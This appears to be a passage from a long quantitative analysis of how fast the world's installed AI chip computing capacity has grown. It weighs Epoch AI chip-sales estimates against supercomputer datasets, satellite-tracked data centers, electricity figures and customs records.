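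The dataset omits retirements and chips sold before 2022. The older chips hardly affect recent totals. According to the February 2025 study, which probably errs on the high side, Nvidia's stock at the end of 2021 was about 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of 15 million. But Nvidia shipped only about 280,000 H100-equivalents in fiscal 2023, so a running total that begins in 2022 includes less than half of the capacity in service at the end of that year. The 2023 growth rate calculated from that total will be far too high.

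Epoch AI's best-known growth figure avoids this mistake because it measures growth in the computing power sold each quarter, which the missing chips from before 2022 do not distort. Although its title refers to capacity, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* fitted the trend to these quarterly additions and put growth at about 3.3× a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the finding, gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, which corresponds to a doubling time of six to eight months.

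Some designers' records start late, which might inflate the measured growth, because a plain sum rises whenever a designer is added to it. If Nvidia supplied three quarters of the world's additions in 2022, the late entries would add a factor of 1.33 over the whole period, or about 8% a year, which is a fairly small part of the 3.3×.

The 2.3× and 3.3× estimates differ mostly because the studies cover different years. The first study averages over 2019 to 2024 and badly understates 2023, while the second begins in 2022, so the 2023 surge accounts for much of its data. Without the surge, growth in additions falls to the 2.5× a year that Epoch AI found for the period since 2024.

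### The latest total

Not all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to use, the capacity running at the end of 2025 was what designers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million.

Epoch AI has not published a newer total in the same form, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The 8-bit computing power of all the chips sold grew 2.6× between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which would raise the total from 12 million in mid-2025 to about 31 million in mid-2026. Nvidia and Google together added about 6.7 million in the third quarter.

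| Date | Covers | H100-equivalents | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Nvidia only, less failed chips | 3.9 million | 0.8 × 10²² |
| Mid-2025 | All designers tracked | 12 million | 2.4 × 10²² |
| End of 2025 | All designers tracked | 20 million | 4.0 × 10²² |
| Mid-2026 | All designers tracked | about 31 million | 6.1 × 10²² |
| September 2026 | The same, with only Nvidia and Google in the last quarter | about 38 million | 7.5 × 10²² |

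The last figure is slightly low because it leaves out one quarter's sales by Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers. It also counts chips sold, including those not yet in operation. Assuming chips take one quarter to go into operation, about 31 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of September 2026.

### How long the chips last

Only the February 2025 study subtracts retired chips. Epoch AI assumed that chip lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It chose five years as the midpoint between two failure rates. Ostrouchov and colleagues followed 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. Meta's researchers reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, which works out to one per GPU every nine years.

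Technicians can repair many of these faults, so the failure rates give a minimum for how long chips physically last. They don't account for chips retired because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. So far, customers still seem to want the older chips. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Kress, customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Kress was describing the best cases to Nvidia's investors, but a cloud company that can charge that much has little reason to scrap the chips.

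The estimated stock is not very sensitive to the assumed chip lifetime. When Epoch AI changed the mean lifetime from five years to three, its estimate for the end of 2024 was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and with nine years it was 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Growth was 2.3× a year in both cases.

If shipments grow by a steady factor of g each year, chips more than L years old make up 1/gᴸ of everything ever shipped, which explains both results. The table shows the share left in service if every chip lasts exactly L years.

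| Growth factor of additions | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 87% | 97% |
| 2.3 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 3.3 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

If shipments grow 1.5× a year, the installed stock is nearly 40% larger when chips last nine years than when they last three. At 3.3× a year, the difference is about 3%. As long as the growth rate stays constant, so does the share of all shipped computing power still in service, and the stock therefore grows as fast as cumulative shipments, whatever the chips' lifetime.

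Chip lifetimes do affect the stock's growth rate when g changes. If chips last three years and annual growth in additions rises from 1.5× to 2.3×, the share of the running total still in service climbs from 70% to 92%. Over the whole transition, the stock therefore grows about 30% more than the running total does. Ignoring retirements slightly understates such a speed-up. Starting the count in 2022 overstates it, and for 2023 this error is much larger.

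By late 2026, chip lifetimes had little effect on total installed computing power. Chips sold before 2024 account for roughly 2 million of the 38 million H100-equivalents sold, or about 5%. Even if owners had scrapped all of them, the total would still be within the error of the estimates.

### What peak speed leaves out

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads that memory about 1.4 times as fast, which makes it a clearly better chip for many jobs. A count in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect this difference.

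Memory matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and the cache, the saved intermediate results for all the text so far. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes and do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it has to do nearly 600 operations per byte read to run at full speed. A weight stored in one byte requires only two, a multiplication and an addition. Operators compensate by serving many users at once, since the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all of their requests. They can't do the same with the cache because each user's text is different, so with long texts the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.

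AI agents build up very long texts over the many steps of a task. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposed an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each modelled request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, how fast it exchanges data with neighboring chips, and whether it can use shorter number formats.

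In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to the chip counts and estimated 4.6× growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×. Most of the difference from the 2.6× growth in 8-bit computing power comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, above all the GB300, the rack version of the B300. The index counts one GB300 as eight H200s, while by peak speed it equals about two and a half. By mid-2026 the B300 and GB300 provided 47% of the world's agent capacity, and the B200 and GB200 provided another 26%.

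Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled inference capacity from only the GB200 and GB300, which made up about 40% of the supply in FLOP/s at the end of 2025.

On Kimi K3, Blackwell systems delivered about half the output that the index predicted. If every chip fell short by half, agent capacity would still have grown 4.6× over the year. If only Blackwell fell short by half, the mid-2026 total, 73% of which is Blackwell, would drop by more than a third. Growth would then be at least 2.9×, and higher if Blackwell already had a share of the mid-2025 total. Even at 2.9×, agent capacity would have grown somewhat faster than peak speed.

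Other evidence suggests that Blackwell's advantage is real but varies a lot with the test. NVIDIA reported that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s on a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. NVIDIA chose this best case, which covers one model at one required response speed. The ratio is per megawatt, so it cannot be compared directly with the index's eightfold ratio per GPU. The benchmark's texts were also shorter, averaging about 27,000 tokens.

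A simpler correction would be to count memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown 4.1× a year. But that estimate covers only high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, so it leaves out chips from Groq and Cerebras, which keep their memory on the processor itself. Groq's chip would count as zero, although it moves data at 150 terabytes per second, about 15 times as fast as a B200. The omission will matter more now that Nvidia makes an inference chip with Groq's technology.

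Epoch AI expects the growth of agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the whole stock grew 4.6×, and the stock cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. The change from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. By the index, capacity per GPU increases by a factor of eight from the H200 to the GB300, but by only about 2.2 from the GB300 to Nvidia's Rubin.

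## Checks from data centers, electricity and customs records

Most estimates of chip numbers and installed capacity start from Nvidia's and Broadcom's revenue, so one wrong assumption about prices or product mix can distort them all. Announcements of large machines, satellite images, electricity figures and customs records have different weaknesses, so they are useful checks. Few of these sources cover the years before 2023, and those that do are incomplete.

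### Announced supercomputers since 2019

The longest record is the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which is based on what owners say about their machines. It covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Each is a group of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such system at the time. The researchers ran web searches for every 12-day window in the period, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 web pages they found, and checked the candidates by hand.

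The speed of leading systems in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.4× to 2.7×), based on the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. The number of chips per system and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6× a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9× a year and power demand 2.0×.

A single growth rate for the whole period can't reveal a change of pace in 2023. The list of record holders is more informative.

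| Date | Largest known system | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 3,500 | 28,000 | $0.2 billion |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 6,000 | 108,000 | – |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 14,600 | 38,000 | $0.6 billion |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24,600 | 25,000 | $0.9 billion |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 200,000 | $7 billion |

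The record grew about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2022 and 1.3× a year over the next two years, which include ChatGPT's release. It then grew eightfold in nine months, when Elon Musk's company xAI expanded Colossus, its supercomputer in Tennessee.

The flat stretch may partly reflect missing data. Until 2023 the record holders were government machines for scientific research, and governments publicize such projects. Companies often have reasons not to. Their share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so a growing part of the world's capacity belonged to owners less likely to disclose it.

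### Totals for all the known clusters

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) produces a yearly series by adding up every system instead of following the largest. It uses a later version of the same dataset, which Epoch AI maintains. The yearly totals below are sums of the regional figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026).

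| End of | World, 10¹⁸ operations per second (16-bit) | Growth factor | Outside China | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 35 | – | 22 | – |
| 2021 | 71 | 2.0 | 44 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 154 | 2.2 | 108 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 378 | 2.4 | 323 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 1,490 | 3.9 | 1,140 | 3.5 |

In the dataset, growth sped up every year, starting before ChatGPT's release. But it covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so an increase in coverage would also appear as growth.

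The market research firm IDC has estimated China's total 16-bit computing power, which provides a check on the dataset from Pilz and colleagues. IDC's figures, which Pilz and colleagues reproduce, show Chinese capacity growing 2.1× in 2021, 1.7× in 2022, 1.6× in 2023 and 1.7× in 2024. The Chinese systems in the dataset grew 3.5× in 2024, so its coverage of Chinese capacity doubled that year, from 10% to 20%. In the later version of the dataset, which has a much higher Chinese total for 2024, they grew 6.4×. The 3.9× in the world column is therefore too high. IDC's figures also show no speed-up in China after ChatGPT, although US export controls, which began in October 2022, probably held growth back.

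Coverage outside China may have risen too. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 20–37% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia made before 2025, but only 8–16% of the A100s. The totals outside China grew about 2.2× a year over 2021 and 2022 and 3.2× a year over 2023 and 2024. If coverage doubled as H100s replaced A100s, the later rate would be only about 2.3×. The cluster data therefore can't show whether growth sped up, because a plausible rise in coverage would explain almost all of the apparent increase.

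### Satellite images of the largest sites

Satellite images can reveal data centers that their owners haven't announced. Epoch AI uses these images and building permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of large AI data centers. By September 2026 it was tracking 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI bases its world totals on chip sales, so the 44% is not an independent check on those totals.

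These data begin in August 2024, when the largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. That was more than three times the capacity of the largest announced system two months earlier, a Meta cluster. Pilz and colleagues found less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so they could easily have missed a site like this one. Their record for 2022 to 2024 probably understates what companies were building.

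| Date | Site with the largest capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or 2.3× a year. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

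Both rates are higher than the ones Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025 (2.5× for speed and 2.0× for power), but the comparison favors the later period because Epoch AI's series starts just as the record began to jump. Frontier is a fairer starting point because it predates ChatGPT. From Frontier in June 2022 to Meta Prometheus in May 2026, the record grew about 2.7× a year, compared with 1.6× a year between Summit and Frontier. This suggests that the largest sites began to grow faster, though the calculation joins two datasets and AI companies did not build the early record holders.

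Growth would slow if owners built only the projects that Epoch AI knew about in June 2026. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which is growth of about 2.2× a year. Owners could still announce larger projects, but few could be running by then, because even the fastest sites take more than a year to go from empty land to operation.

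Growth at the largest sites is weak evidence of growth in total computing capacity. An owner can put more of its chips on one campus without buying more, and companies have good reason to do this because one large site makes it easier to train a large model.

### Why estimates for late 2025 range from 10 to 30 gigawatts

In January 2026, Epoch AI published two estimates of AI's power needs, eight days apart. The first was more than 10 GW for the chips alone, and the second was about 30 GW for whole data centers, which is close to the peak demand of New York State.

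Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by 2.5 to estimate total power, allowing for processors, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW for the chips, which is consistent with "more than 10". Pilz and colleagues used a slightly lower multiplier of 2.2 for 2025, combining 2.03 for the rest of the server hardware and 1.10 for the building, which would give a total of about 27 GW.

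The 30 GW figure is an upper limit on the power AI drew from the grid, because reaching it would require every chip sold to be running at full power. If only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, the facilities would have needed about 24 GW at full power, and their average use would have been lower.

Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reported an estimate of about 5 GW for the United States in August 2025. This may well be another count of chips alone, which would explain why it looks far too low next to 30 GW for the world. The 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 would have had a rated power of about 7 GW, and roughly two-thirds of them were in the United States.

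Electricity estimates that reach back before ChatGPT are scarce. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives 0.4 GW in 2020, 4.3 GW in 2023 and a projected 21 GW in 2025. Growth is 2.2× a year in both intervals, which would mean the pace did not change.

Three data points are weak evidence for that. The interval from 2020 to 2023 includes the 2023 surge in chip sales, so it isn't a clean "before" period. The figures also come from more than one source and may not cover the same territory. Using Epoch AI's 30 GW instead of the projected 21 GW raises growth after 2023 to 2.6× a year.

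Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems' speed per watt improved 1.34× a year, so growth in electrical power also understates growth in computing capacity. If the world's stock of chips improved at the same rate, 2.2× growth in power would mean about 3× growth in computing capacity.

### What customs records show

Most AI servers cross a border before anyone uses them, so customs offices record them independently of Nvidia's accounts, but they are hard to identify in the records. The US has a customs code for GPUs, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it are far smaller than Nvidia's production would suggest, probably because most GPUs arrive inside servers or on circuit boards. They instead used three broader codes, which cover servers, graphics cards and computer parts.

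Data on worldwide imports under these codes are available from 2018. The table gives yearly averages of the Federal Reserve's quarterly index and, for comparison, the growth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the nearest fiscal year.

| Year | Import index (first quarter of 2018 = 100) | Growth factor | Growth factor, Nvidia data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 107 | – | 1.52 |
| 2019 | 101 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
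| 2020 | 103 | 1.03 | 2.24 |
| 2021 | 121 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| 2022 | 129 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| 2023 | 116 | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| 2024 | 182 | 1.58 | 2.42 |

Imports under these codes fell by a tenth in 2023, while Nvidia's data-center revenue tripled. AI hardware was still a small part of the total. Countries imported about $278 billion of goods under these codes in 2022, when Nvidia's data-center revenue was $15 billion, and a slump in ordinary servers and computer parts in 2023 hid the rise in AI hardware. The index therefore can't be used to estimate growth in the years before ChatGPT. It may also count some hardware twice, since Mexico imports parts from Taiwan and sends assembled machines to the United States.

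Customs records are narrower, but they confirm the timing of the sudden rise in mid-2023 and don't rely on Nvidia's accounts. US imports from Taiwan under the code for servers averaged $0.3 billion a month in the first half of 2023, rose to $0.9 billion in July and stayed near $1 billion until November. Taiwan's export records show the same jump in July, from $0.3 billion to $1.05 billion. Nvidia's revenue jumped in the quarter that ended on 30 July.

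The size of the step is less certain than its date. US imports from Taiwan under all three codes combined were only 1.6 times as large in the second half of 2023 as in the first. The two countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 both recorded about $13 billion of trade under the three codes, but the United States put most of it under servers, while Taiwan spread it almost evenly across the three.

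The rise in AI trade appears later in broader measures. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared US imports of AI-related goods, including cooling and electrical equipment, with all other imports. The two began to diverge in early 2024, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, and by 2025 AI-related imports were 73% above their 2023 level, while other imports had grown 3%. UA.News' *US goods imports hit record $365.3 billion in October* puts AI-related imports at $116 billion in September 2026, nearly four times the monthly level of 2023.

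### Where the chips went

Epoch AI has also combined customs records with estimates of China's own production to work out where the chips ended up. In October 2026 it estimated that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The American share of computing power rose from 60–63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures given in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. The rise from about 62% to 72% means that computing power sent to the United States grew about 16% faster in 2025 than the world total, so American data alone would overstate the speed of the boom. China received 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were slower.

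Customs records can miss smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

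That also helps explain why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gave a much lower figure for China, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Ownership differs from location, since foreign companies can run data centers in China and Chinese companies can run them abroad. But if 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, that total is about 2 million, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide, in line with the customs-based share.

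Smuggled chips barely affect world growth rates. Nvidia books the sale whichever country the chip reaches.

### Packaging and memory

The supply of parts offers another check because the slowest supplier limits chip output. The scarcest inputs have been high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, TSMC's process for joining the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

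In late 2024 and early 2025 the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. Their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC added capacity, and memory then became the bottleneck. Nvidia alone used about 45% of the world's high-bandwidth memory at the start of 2024 and more than 75% at the end of 2025. The four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced silicon wafers, for which they compete with makers of phones and PCs.

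Epoch AI checks its chip counts by calculating how much packaging and memory its estimated chip sales would have required, then comparing the result with other analysts' estimates of supply. If it had badly overcounted chips in late 2024, it would have found the four companies using more packaging than TSMC could produce. Undercounts are harder to detect this way because they would look like spare capacity.

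The four companies' spending on components rose 2.4-fold, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. That fits the growth in computing power better than the growth in chip numbers, because newer chips carry much more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

The estimates begin in 2024, so they can't show how fast these supplies grew before ChatGPT, but they suggest that limited supply slowed growth afterwards. If factories were already producing as many packaged chips as they could in late 2024, growth in that period depended on how quickly TSMC could add equipment, and demand might have supported faster growth.

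### From shipment to use

Customs records show that servers reached the United States in the same quarter that Nvidia booked the sales, so most of the delay before a chip is in use probably comes after they arrive.

The cluster totals give a rough measure of the delay between shipment and operation. Inside and outside China combined, owners started up 2.7 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2022, and 5.0 times as much in 2024 as in 2023. Nvidia's shipments of computing power grew about 4.3× in 2023 and 2.8× in 2024. Over the two years the increases are nearly the same, 13× for clusters and 12× for shipments. One would expect this pattern if many of the H100s that Nvidia shipped in late 2023 went into operation in 2024.

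Late announcements could produce the same pattern, because owners sometimes announce a machine months after switching it on, and Pilz and colleagues usually had to use the date of the first report. Better coverage in 2024 would also exaggerate that year's growth. The comparison therefore supports a delay but doesn't show how many months it lasted.

Construction records show how large a batch can go into operation at one site. Epoch AI recorded no working capacity at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin on 28 January 2026 and 450,000 H100-equivalents on 16 April. That is about 180,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 15% of the computing power that Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft must have received many of them weeks or months before they went into operation, although it may have switched them on in stages not visible in satellite images.

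The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A single rack could then need as much power at its peak as 65 households. Older data centers lack the wiring and cooling for such racks, so new chips also need new buildings. The agency also warns that makers of transformers and power electronics may struggle to keep up.

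By 2026, however, chips were scarce as well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production was limiting the growth of AI computing capacity. Companies with large numbers of chips sitting in warehouses for lack of power would have had little reason to pay rising prices for more. Some buyers may still have had chips waiting while others had finished buildings but no chips to put in them.

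The delay affects totals more than growth rates. If every chip takes three months to go into operation, running capacity follows cumulative sales a quarter later and grows by the same factor. The delay distorts the growth rate only when its length changes. If it lengthened from three months to six while sales were growing 2.5× a year, running capacity would be about 20% lower than with a constant delay. That would reduce one year's growth factor by a fifth and leave growth in later years unaffected.

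## Did growth speed up after ChatGPT, or rise once?

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 analysis by Juniewicz and You of Epoch AI, addresses this question most directly. It found that quarterly additions grew roughly 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the capacity companies built after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then the stronger GPT-4, and says the H100 led the surge.

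Growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowing was not statistically significant. It may reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data ended with Nvidia's quarter to July 2026, before the company had recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

When performance per dollar improves slowly, additions to computing capacity can slow even while customers spend more. Epoch AI has calculated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter. That amount grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell replaced Hopper. By mid-2026 customers were still buying mostly Blackwell, so Nvidia's additions could grow only about as fast as its revenue. Consistent with this, growth in Nvidia's additions fell from 2.9× in the year to the third quarter of 2025 to about 2.0× in the year after, while growth in its data-center revenue rose from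 1.7× to 2.1×.

Nvidia's next results allow a rough check, because Tom's Hardware reported nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue for the quarter to October 2026. If four-fifths of that paid for chips and servers, the same money would have bought about 370,000 B300s, or 940,000 H100-equivalents. If Rubin also offers twice as much peak speed per dollar as the B300, about the gain that Blackwell brought over Hopper, Nvidia added about 5.6 million H100-equivalents. An estimate that counts all the spending as B300s gives 4.7 million. Growth over the year would then have been 2.4× instead of 2.0×. A lull could therefore account for most of the apparent slowing, but Nvidia hasn't published the Rubin prices needed to confirm this.

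The October analysis has no data from before 2022, so it can't show whether 2.5× is faster than the earlier growth rate. That rate has to come from another source.

### Installed capacity year by year since 2018

The February 2025 study of Nvidia's GPUs has the longest series of installed capacity. Epoch AI summarized it as growth of 2.3× a year since 2019, but the study's table lists the stock in every quarter. Dividing each fourth-quarter total by the one a year earlier gives yearly growth factors, which the study does not include. Net additions are the year's increase in the stock, after subtracting failed chips.

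| End of | Capacity, 10²⁰ FLOP/s (16-bit) | Growth factor | Net additions, 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.26 | – | 0.23 | – |
| 2019 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 14 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 39 | 2.7 | 25 | 4.3 |

On these figures the surge came in 2024, not in 2023, when Nvidia's compute revenue jumped.

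The likely reason is that the study dates chips by when they appeared in working data centers, not by when Nvidia sold them. Epoch AI's later estimates of quarterly sales allow a test of this. The table below counts Nvidia's sales by the year of sale, then by the year each chip would have entered use after a delay of one quarter or two. It scales up the first quarter of 2022 to make up for a missing month and assumes sales of 60,000 H100-equivalents in each of the last two quarters of 2021, slightly below the level of early 2022.

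| Nvidia's additions, H100-equivalents | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth factor, 2023 | Growth factor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 study | 530,000 | 580,000 | 2.5 million | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Sales, no delay | 290,000 | 1.1 million | 3.3 million | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Sales, one quarter's delay | 280,000 | 720,000 | 2.5 million | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Sales, two quarters' delay | 260,000 | 450,000 | 2.0 million | 1.7 | 4.5 |

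A delay of one quarter is enough to move the fastest growth from 2023 to 2024 and reproduces the study's additions for 2024 almost exactly. A delay of this length is realistic. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery, though by the end of that year it took only weeks.

But the delay is only part of the reason 2023 looks flat. The main reason is that the study overcounts A100s, which makes its 2022 total almost twice the computing power Nvidia sold that year.

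Moving chips between 2023 and 2024 can't change the total for the two years. In the study, capacity grew 4.6× over those two years, or 2.1× a year, which is slower than in any of the three years before. That would mean growth slowed after ChatGPT, which is hard to believe because Nvidia's compute revenue in those two years was seven times what it was in the previous two. The study's estimates are fair up to 2021 but poor after that.

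### Dollars, chips, additions and capacity side by side

A better series combines the study's figures up to the end of 2021 with Epoch AI's sales estimates from 2022 on. The table below gives growth factors for Nvidia alone. The revenue column uses the nearest fiscal year, and the last column is calculated as if owners retired no chips after 2021.

| Year | Compute revenue | Flagship GPUs shipped | Additions | Installed capacity |
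|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.0 | – | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | 1.7 | – | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 1.6 | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 1.4 | – | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Shipments of flagship GPUs had grown by a factor of roughly 1.15 to 1.3 a year before 2023, so 2024 stands out far more in chip shipments than in any other measure. Revenue had its best year in 2023. The surge is barely visible in installed capacity, whose growth factor rose from about 2.2 before 2023 to about 2.8 afterwards and has stayed there for three years.

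A one-time jump in additions also makes the stock grow faster until it has caught up, so this may not be a lasting rise in the growth rate, although it looks like one. The stock was still catching up in 2025, when the total for all the designers' chips tripled while additions grew 2.7×, according to Epoch AI.

Yearly totals also make growth look too small in 2023 and too large in 2024, because Nvidia's sales took off in the middle of 2023 and that year's total includes several slow months. Comparing fourth quarters avoids this. Nvidia's additions grew 5.8× between the fourth quarters of 2022 and 2023, which matches Epoch AI's "roughly 6×". Growth then slowed to 2.8× and 2.4× in the next two years.

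### How much the old trend depends on the V100

From 2018 to 2022, Nvidia's additions to computing capacity grew 2.0× a year measured in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.5× a year in 8-bit, based on a straight line fitted to their logarithms. The 8-bit rate is higher because the V100, which made up nearly all the additions of 2018 and 2019, counts for only half as much in that format. Since the end of 2023, additions have grown 2.6× a year in either format.

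| Nvidia's additions | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth a year, 2018 to 2022 | 2.0× | 2.5× |
| Growth a year, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Multiple of the old trend, fourth quarter of 2023 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Multiple of the old trend, fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The answer depends largely on how to value a chip from 2017. Measured by 16-bit performance, additions to capacity rose to about twice the old trend and then kept growing faster than it, so growth sped up as well as rising once. Measured by 8-bit performance, additions rose to about one and a half times the old trend and stayed close to that multiple, so the growth rate barely changed.

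The 16-bit measure is probably fairer, because people who bought V100s trained their models in 16 bits and had no use for an 8-bit rating. The newer chips' growth is the same by either measure. Epoch AI assumed that chips made up 80% of Nvidia's data-center revenue throughout, but they made up almost all of it in 2018 and 2019, before Nvidia bought Mellanox. The study therefore undercounts early V100s by about a fifth. Correcting this also lowers the old trend, to about 1.9× in 16 bits and 2.3× in 8 bits.

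Still, a trend based on five points is uncertain. Growth in those years ranged from 1.2× to 2.9×, and the scatter alone gives a 90% interval of 1.7× to 2.4× for the 16-bit trend and 1.9× to 3.3× for the 8-bit one. The recent 2.6× is just above the first interval and well inside the second. The intervals don't include errors in the study itself, which could easily be larger than the gap.

### Records that start late

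Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of 3.3× growth a year since 2022 partly reflects changes in coverage. The underlying total includes Google only from the end of 2022 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, and it rises each time a company is added.

According to the analysis, the effect is probably minimal because the three designers added late accounted for less than 10% of chip production in the first quarter of 2024. Its own table doesn't support this. They supplied about 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter, or about 19% after Epoch AI later corrected Amazon's figures. The table's total rose 73% from the last quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, while the combined additions of Nvidia and Google, which the table covers in both quarters, rose only 30%.

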